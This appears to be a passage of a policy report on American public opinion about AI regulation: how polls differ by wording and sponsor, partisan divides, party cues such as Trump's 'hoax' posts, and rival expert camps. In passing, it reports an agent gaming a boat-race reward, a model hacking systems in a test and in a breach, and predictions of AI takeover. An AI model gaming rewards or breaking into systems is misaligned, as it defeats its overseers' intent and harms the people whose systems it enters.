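Many people make the same mistakes about AI. If the Searchlight respondents who didn't know how a chatbot answers had guessed at random, each of the three wrong answers would have drawn about 24 percent. Instead, 45 percent said it uses a database, 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a human types in the background. In Pew's June survey, three times as many people said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was.

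Larry Bartels has estimated how much this kind of error matters in elections. For the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, he calculated how people would have voted if they had been as well informed as the best-informed voters of similar age, income, education and other traits. Incumbents did about five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats about two points better, either of which could decide a close race.

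A second defense of uninformed voters is that they can use shortcuts. In November 1988 Californians voted on five long, technical ballot measures on insurance reform. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists backed rival versions. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls, asking what they knew about the measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. He reported in a 1994 article that people who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted quite differently. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could learn most of what she needed by knowing that insurers opposed a measure.

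This worked because insurers had a fairly clear interest and voters understood it. AI companies' positions are harder to interpret. TechNet wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one national framework, and its president, Moore (2025), argued that a patchwork of state laws would hamper American competitiveness. A voter who distrusts the industry could reasonably decide to oppose preemption. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act combined preemption with new federal duties on the companies, and she can't judge the whole bill just by knowing that the industry likes half of it. People in the industry also disagree about policy. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, has proposed a waiting period that would slow his own company down.

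Lupia showed that voters with a shortcut behaved like well-informed voters. Even with a perfectly clear signal, voters could still be wrong, because well-informed voters can be wrong too, especially about a technology on which experts disagree.

### How much depends on the wording

Preemption is the clearest example, because several groups polled on it while Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill. TechNet supported it. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, led more than 250 organizations in opposing it. The conservative Institute for Family Studies, which had repeatedly warned about preemption, also opposed it. The two opponents' poll questions appear in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) and the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university survey not tied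 to a campaign, followed a few months later.

| Poll | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, Nov. 22–24, 2025 (1,978 registered voters) | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress, Nov. 24–25, 2025 (2,257 likely voters) | Whether states "should be allowed to make their own laws" on AI | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% not sure |
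| Institute for Family Studies, late 2025 (voters) | Whether Congress should add a provision to a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating" AI | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb. 17–Mar. 20, 2026 (1,330 adults) | Whether the federal government or the states should "take the lead" | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

The answers conflict less than they seem to, even though the first row appears to show support for preemption and the third firm opposition. TechNet made people choose between one policy and fifty, with no option for "not sure" or for both. Many people apparently do want both. When Demand Progress offered a federal minimum that states could exceed, 53 percent chose it, and 34 percent chose a single standard that states could not add to. Excluding the third of Annenberg's respondents who were not sure, 78 percent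 wanted the federal government to lead, which is close to TechNet's figure. The evidence is consistent with a public that wants Congress to act first but does not want it to stop states from regulating. The military bill in the third question probably added some opposition from people who dislike unrelated provisions in must-pass bills.

The large differences come from the answer options, and extra arguments seem to have much less effect. TechNet asked its question before and after respondents went through about a dozen items on the dangers of fragmented state laws. Nearly all the items favored TechNet's side, but support for a national policy rose only from 71 to 75 percent. In an April 2023 experiment, YouGov gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favor, and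 60 percent with arguments on both sides.

Questions that invite people to agree with a statement are less trustworthy. Every such statement in TechNet's November poll won between 60 and 71 percent agreement. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) showed voters quotations from five public figures without naming them. More people agreed than disagreed with each quotation, including both Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and the investor Marc Andreessen's view that AI may be the best thing our civilization has created. Andreessen's margin was one point.

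Even how optimistic Americans seem about AI depends on what the pollster asks. TechNet found 55 percent optimistic that AI tools would have a positive effect on their own lives. Annenberg asked about the effect on the country over ten years, and only 17 percent expected it to be positive. In March 2026 a survey by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom found 40 percent excited and 23 percent concerned, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). In October Navigator asked whether people felt more hopeful or more anxious, and 27 percent chose hopeful while 40 percent chose anxious.

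Questions that set safety against innovation give more consistent answers, though the margins vary greatly. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted among 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18. Asked which regulations should come first, 80 percent chose protecting the public interest and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. The wording made the first option easy to pick, because hardly anyone opposes the public interest.

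Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, about stricter AI rules that might lose the United States its lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness and for keeping America's lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same combination: people wanted AI development to slow down, but they also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough for the country to slow down and stay ahead. Otherwise Congress would have to choose, and few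 of these polls measure how much of the lead voters would give up for how much safety.

An experiment can get closer to that kind of trade-off. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one influenced the choice.

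Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56 percent of the time to 44. That was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The method differs too much from Fox's to compare the numbers directly, but 56 to 44 looks like a real preference that people will weigh against other things, while Fox's 80 to 19 could be mistaken for a demand for safety at any cost.

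### What Congress can take from the polls

Polls with different wording and sponsors all find that far more Americans want more AI regulation than want less. Annenberg found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent too much. Navigator found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less, with support for more up six points since December 2025. In Demand Progress's poll, 68 percent worried more about too little AI regulation and 21 percent about too much. The same respondents split 45 to 44 on regulating business in general, so their answers about AI did not simply reflect a liking for regulation. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

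More knowledge would probably not reverse public support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, and the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests the same, though its quiz was flawed. Both findings are correlations, and only experiments with information and discussion can settle whether people change their minds when they learn more.

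Some priorities look just as firm. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. People also distinguish between harms. In Toscano and Stone's survey, about 70 percent of voters said a company should face major fines if its AI gave instructions to a terrorist or shut down a power plant, 58 percent if it caused a major error in a legal case, and 43 percent if it gave a student wrong answers. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, is critical of the industry, but a public that merely wanted to punish AI companies would not have drawn those distinctions.

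Polls are a much poorer guide to how Congress should regulate. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), a survey for a Harvard center found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the same month, Navigator let people pick the three bodies they would most trust with the job. Only 33 percent included a new federal agency, while 48 percent included independent experts outside government and industry. People like the idea of an agency, particularly a bipartisan one, but less so when they see the alternatives. In Fox's poll, 54 percent gave a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the technology industry, and 51 percent gave a great deal to the federal government. Voters also split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries.

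Majorities will even support methods that contradict each other. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Regulating it like software and regulating it like pharmaceuticals each drew more support than the pause, although a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine and a software company usually doesn't. Lundgren and Tallberg saw the same tolerance when they asked people to rate each proposal separately, and even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint of the scale.

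Testing before release is the hardest case to classify. A University of Maryland survey found that 79 percent favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, almost unchanged from 81 percent in 2024. In Demand Progress's poll, 86 percent wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing a new model, while 7 percent chose the only alternative offered, letting developers judge for themselves. These results suggest that most Americans don't want to leave safety entirely to the companies, but they don't show whether people prefer Schiff's license, government evaluators inside the companies or Trahan's independent testers. A senator who votes for licensing can fairly claim that the public wants stricter oversight, but to claim that it wants licensing, she would need a poll in which people chose it when independent audits were also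 an option.

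## Is AI policy becoming a partisan issue?

AI policy is less partisan than most national issues, but Republicans and Democrats have begun to diverge on parts of it. Majorities of both say the government has done too little to regulate AI. The two groups differ more about how dangerous AI is, and far more about how well President Trump is handling it. Those differences could spread to licensing, liability and the other choices before Congress. That depends partly on how readily voters adopt their leaders' positions, which researchers disagree about.

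### Disagreement, dislike and sorting

"Partisan" can mean that the parties disagree about a policy, that their supporters dislike each other, or that a person's party has come to predict their position on an issue. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

Disagreement is the easiest to measure. A pollster asks everyone the same question and subtracts one party's percentage from the other's. If 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans want more regulation, the gap is 22 points, even though majorities of both parties want it.

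The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, measures dislike by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Americans' average rating of the opposing party fell from just under 50 degrees in the late 1970s to about 20 by 2020. People can dislike the other party this much and still agree with it about AI, but a senator may then suffer politically for being seen to cooperate.

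Political scientists say opinion is "sorting" when party comes to predict it, and they measure this by tracking the correlation between the two. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between the two parties, and 50 of them favor licensing AI models. If those 50 are also split evenly between the parties, the correlation is zero. If 45 are Democrats and five are Republicans, it is 0.8, though overall support is still 50 percent. Voters can sort by switching parties, but Matthew Levendusky found in *The Partisan Sort* (2009) that they more often keep their party and change their views.

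A gap in opinion between Democrats and Republicans does not prove that voters see an issue as partisan. Young adults lean Democratic and tend to worry more about AI, so some gap would appear even if nobody connected AI with either party.

### Polls by party

The partisan gap in support for AI regulation halved among local elected officials between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. In both years, Republican and Democratic officials disagreed more about policy than about how AI would affect the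 country.

Among the general public in 2025, Republicans and Democrats were also about equally concerned about AI but differed in whom they trusted to regulate it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats in a June survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Democratic figure had risen from 31 percent in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen nine points since 2023. In a separate survey that March, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The percentages were roughly reversed for the European Union.

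Trump had returned to office two months before the March 2025 survey, so many people probably answered with his administration in mind. People can also distrust the current government and still want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey in February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

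The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July. The figures were now 80 and 58 percent, and the Republican rise was small enough that it could be due to chance. Opposition to building a data center nearby rose much more, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The parties moved in the same direction on these questions, and the gap on data centers shrank by three points. If AI were quickly becoming a partisan issue, they should have moved apart.

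Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of AI companies. Axios (2026) compared reputation scores from its annual Harris poll and found that OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The gap for Anthropic was one point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans' opinions of AI companies therefore seem to depend partly on each company's relationship with Trump, though two years of scores for a handful of firms cannot establish that.

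Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in their beliefs about the worst risks. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Several pollsters returned to the subject in September and October 2026, after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The table below compares Annenberg's summer result with four of these polls: *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters; an AP-NORC survey, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026); YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans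 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
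| Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 | Los Angeles Times |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

The question that names Trump produces by far the largest gap between the parties. Among the risks, they differ most about inequality, which they disagreed about long before chatbots. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems. Legislators who read that Democrats and Republicans are 68 points apart on AI should therefore check whether the poll question mentioned Trump.

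Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll found that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51 to 46 percent, a lead within the margin of error. By September, Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side would handle it better. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight.

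Voters in the November midterms did not always vote according to these views. More than half said AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans were opponents too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

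### Divisions inside the parties

Republicans have been publicly split over AI policy since at least November 2025. Trump and his technology adviser at the time, David Sacks, wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and the industry supported them. Populist and religious conservatives worried about children, jobs and the power of large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected that states must keep the right to make their own laws. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's policy on an adviser from "Big Tech" whose interests, he said, conflicted with those of the party's base (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

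Trump's "hoax" posts widened the split. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makers 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Some donors were also dismayed. One said that AI might not kill us all but "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year", according to Politico reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Another donor thought voters cared about data centers and fuel prices but hardly at all about AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president's approach, saying that Republican incumbents generally believed the United States must not fall behind China.

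Republican voters are divided as well. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15 asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent said yes and 40 percent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze (2026). Harris voters favored a pause by 58 to 28 percent. In an earlier Politico poll, described in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13 percent of Trump voters said the federal government should stay out and leave AI to the market.

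Democrats mostly agree that Congress should regulate AI but disagree about how far it should go. Their proposals range from Trahan's independent testing to the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut has said that people want AI but also want protection from abuse, which falls well short of supporting a ban. Some Democratic professionals work for the AI industry. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, speaks for the industry's main super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

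### How leaders turn an issue into a party issue

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how public opinion divides by party in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Journalists report political leaders' positions and identify each leader's party. People who follow politics hear these positions and tend to accept those from their own side and reject those from the other. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind, which by then come mostly from their own party. People who ignore politics change their opinions less because they never hear the positions. If a party's leaders disagree with one another, its supporters divide too.

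In a post on September 14, 2026, Trump blamed "Radical Left" Democrats for the "AI hoax" and compared it to warnings about global warming. This was a clear party cue, meaning a signal that one's party or its leader backs or opposes a position. It gave Republicans who had no view of AI risk a reason to associate worry about it with Democrats, and it could also give Democrats a reason to worry more.

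In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong party cues can be. He gave liberal and conservative undergraduates a description of either a very generous or a very harsh welfare program. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the harsh one. Other students also learned that one party's lawmakers backed the program and the other's opposed it. These students followed their party almost regardless of what the program offered. Liberals supported the harsh program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did. The students believed that the program's content had persuaded them and that party influenced other people more.

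An experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, published in 2019, used real issues and a real leader instead of the invented programs Cohen had shown his students. In January 2017 they asked about 1,300 Americans about ten policies, including the minimum wage, immigration and gun background checks. Some respondents were told that Trump supported the liberal position, others that he supported the conservative one, and a control group was told nothing about him. Both messages were believable because Trump had taken both sides of these issues at different times. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump supported. The effect was strongest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives.

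Following a cue can be a sensible shortcut for someone with no time to study a bill. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, has described a more troubling tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's group's position, which he calls identity-protective cognition. In a study that circulated in 2013, he and his colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. In one version the numbers were as follows.

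| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 percent improved, against 84 percent of those who did not use it, so the cream did harm. At a glance it seems to work, because the largest number, 223, is the number of users who improved. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

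Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime rates in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The effect was larger among people who were good with numbers: a politically welcome answer raised the chance of getting it right by about 45 percentage points among the highly numerate, compared with about 25 among the less numerate. Kahan argues that this can be rational for the individual, because one person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on the law, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. If AI became an issue like guns, a technically skilled voter might examine a worrying test result carefully for flaws and accept a reassuring one with little scrutiny.

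The finding about numeracy is less certain than the others. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large national sample.

### Evidence that voters also listen to arguments

Most people in these experiments knew little about the policy. In 2011, John Bullock published two experiments that gave participants more information. Participants read articles about proposed changes to health care for the poor, and Bullock varied both what the proposal would do and which party's legislators supported it. Those who had read a reasonable amount about the proposal responded to its content at least as much as to the party cue, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy.

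In a 2019 review of research on climate change, James Druckman and Mary McGrath questioned the evidence for motivated reasoning, pointing out that people who sincerely want the right answer will still reach different conclusions if they trust different sources. Suppose Anthropic announces that a model hacked a company during a test, and a Republican voter dismisses the announcement. She may be protecting her standing with other Republicans. Or she may believe that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to get rules that hurt its competitors, a belief that would make her response reasonable. A survey would record the same answer in both cases. But hearing the same thing from a source she trusts, such as a military laboratory, should change her mind only if she dismissed the announcement because she distrusts Anthropic.

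*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that tried to separate the two explanations. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. With no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the chatbot was still fairly persuasive, but agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The people who had been warned also wrote more and argued harder. This looks like motivated reasoning, because people who had merely stopped trusting the chatbot might have been expected to lose interest. Yet the warning had no larger effect on strong partisans or on people who especially distrusted the other party, who have the most reason to defend their side.

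Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand ran the most direct test of whether a leader's position can stop supporters from responding to arguments. Their 2023 study covered 24 policy issues and 4,531 Americans. Some participants read an argument with evidence against their leader's position, some learned what Trump or Joe Biden thought, and some got both. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed with it as on people who didn't. As a hypothetical example, if Trump's opposition cut Republican support for licensing by eight points and a good argument raised it by four, the two together would leave support four points lower instead of eight.

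These results conflict less than they seem to. Cues matter most when people have little other information, as in Cohen's study, and most voters know little about the AI bills. Leaders can therefore probably shift opinion on preemption or the definition of a catastrophic risk quite easily. The general wish for safety should be harder to shift, because voters can base it on their own experience and on news of incidents.

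### Trump's positions as a test

Trump has changed direction on AI often enough since late 2025 to provide a rough natural experiment. In December 2025 he signed an order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order set the ideological lines for the coming campaign and could divide Trump's own coalition because it favored technology companies over ordinary consumers.

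Republicans did not turn against AI regulation after Trump moved to block it in the states. In late November, just before his order, 62 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats told Demand Progress (2025) that they worried more about too little AI regulation than too much. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that, days after the order, eight in ten voters wanted careful rather than rapid development, including majorities of every group it covered. Annenberg's figure of 53 percent of Republicans the following spring isn't directly comparable with the earlier 62 percent, because Annenberg let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", and 38 percent of Republicans did. When Annenberg asked largely the same people the same question that summer, that share had fallen to 31 percent.

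By May 2026, White House officials had said that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced models for national security risks before release. That month, 750 Republican voters were told about the plan in a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and 77 percent supported it. A month later the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models, and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The 13-point difference is about the size one would expect from a presidential endorsement, but the words "national security" could equally explain it, and the May poll had no comparison group that heard the question without Trump's name.

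On September 14, Trump posted that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was a strong and smart president, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). The *Trump and AI* poll began the next day and found that 73 percent of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. While 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were not sure about it. Asked what Trump cared about most, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation and 28 percent said safety.

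Many Republicans had therefore either missed the cue or heard several conflicting ones. In his posts that day, Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. On September 29 he signed the White House accord on monitoring frontier models, which seems inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax. Elon Musk, one of Trump's donors, had supported a slowdown. In Zaller's account, mixed messages like these should divide Republicans, and about half of them said in the AP-NORC survey later that month that AI was developing too fast.

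The years-long trend could still reflect Trump's influence. Liberals became much more worried about human extinction between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives stayed where they were. AI became far more capable in that period, and its developers issued louder warnings. Perhaps conservatives would have grown more worried too if Trump had not reassured them, or perhaps liberals grew more worried partly because Trump and the industry had become allies. We can't tell from the polls, because nobody knows what opinion would have been under a different president. A pollster could learn more with Barber and Pope's method, by telling a random half of Republicans about the accord and the other half about the "hoax" posts before asking both groups about mandatory testing.

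Trump may also be a weak messenger on AI. A Quinnipiac University poll from September 24 to 27 found that 25 percent of Americans approved of his handling of AI and 58 percent disapproved, worse than his ratings on the economy or the war with Iran, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*. Those numbers include Democrats, who disapprove of most of what he does. But Republicans' uncertainty about his AI policy suggests that the party's position was still open to argument in the fall.

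### When party conflict helps

A debate without party conflict would not necessarily be a good one. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association, led by E. E. Schattschneider, complained that the Democratic and Republican parties were too much alike. If both parties offer the same program, voters cannot choose between policies and don't know whom to blame when a policy fails. On AI, Schiff's license and Trump's voluntary accord give voters a real choice. If Democrats pass licensing and it drives research abroad, or if Republicans block it and a model causes a disaster, voters will know which party to hold responsible.

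Opponents also have a motive to find weak points that allies would overlook. When Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, made a substantive objection to the accord, replying that a new name did not address the risks and that the administration was asking AI companies to police themselves. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Amodei had predicted that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. It is reasonable to ask about the companies' motives, but calling that prediction a hoax does not show whether it is true.

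How far apart the parties are affects how people respond to arguments. In experiments on oil drilling and immigration published in 2013, Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other. Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when they read that the parties were not far apart. When they read that the parties were sharply polarized, they followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and were more confident in the opinions they formed. Tappin's team found that party cues interfered less with arguments, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The finding is still a reason to prefer a debate in which some Republicans support federal testing and some Democrats oppose licensing, because voters then have to look at more than the party label.

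Even a clear choice between the parties does limited good if voters cannot act on it. A Republican who opposed a local data center in November 2026 may have had only one candidate who agreed with her, and her single vote also had to cover taxes, abortion and immigration, on which she and that candidate disagreed. She can learn from party conflict where each side stands on AI, but she may have to persuade her own party to change.

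## Why do AI experts and advocates form opposing camps?

The experts and advocates who advise Congress are also divided, but not along party lines. Many belong to camps, groups that share a view of AI's main danger or promise and tend to trust their own members' claims. Most legislators cannot check those claims, so they often have to choose whom to believe. That choice is easier if they know what each camp argues and how much of the disagreement is about evidence.

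### Five views of advanced AI

One camp mainly fears that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic's head of policy called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Clark, 2025). He described a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he then worked, in which researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for a high score. The program drove the boat in circles to hit the same target repeatedly for points, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem because developers can only reward something that roughly matches what they want.

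The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because a modern agent got into real systems. Neither case shows that an AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. This camp favors testing before release and a power to stop dangerous models, and some members want a pause or a ban. Much of its research money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which belongs to the same camp, launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, according to Dawn.

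David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, speaks for people who want fast development and light regulation. Sacks wrote in August that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while his side considers it "too powerful to centralize". He called a federal regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such queues (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

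This camp can point to the American software industry, which grew enormously without licensing. Sacks argued in August 2025 that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which is evidence against the fear that a single company will pull away. But several competing companies could each release a dangerous model. The camp wants one light federal standard in place of state laws. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and some AI companies provide much of its money, including for election campaigns.

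Researchers who study AI's present harms tend to think that both of these camps exaggerate what it can do. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a technology that will solve climate change can be used to excuse almost any harm today. These researchers' best evidence comes from products already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. AI Now wants companies to have to prove that products are safe before selling them. It also wants tougher antitrust enforcement and more power for workers. Its funders have included the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

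The camp's doubts about AGI have less support. Both AI Now and Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, rely on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the big advances of 2026. Respondents were also judging a method rather than predicting a date, so they could have answered "unlikely" while expecting someone to find a better method soon.

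The China-first camp thinks the main danger is losing the race to China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Sacks has said that China is the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on this rivalry.

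People who agree that China is the rival can still want opposite policies. Sacks cites China as a reason not to regulate. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered that a state law covering only the largest companies was a much smaller threat to the American lead than selling China advanced chips it cannot make itself. Supporters of chip sales argue that a ban would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and sell them to the rest of the world. In January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The interviewer Derek Thompson then asked Clark why private companies should build something comparable to nuclear weapons at all. Clark replied that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory.

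Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that an invention changes the economy only as fast as people can reorganize their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by fixing software flaws faster, than restrict what companies may build.

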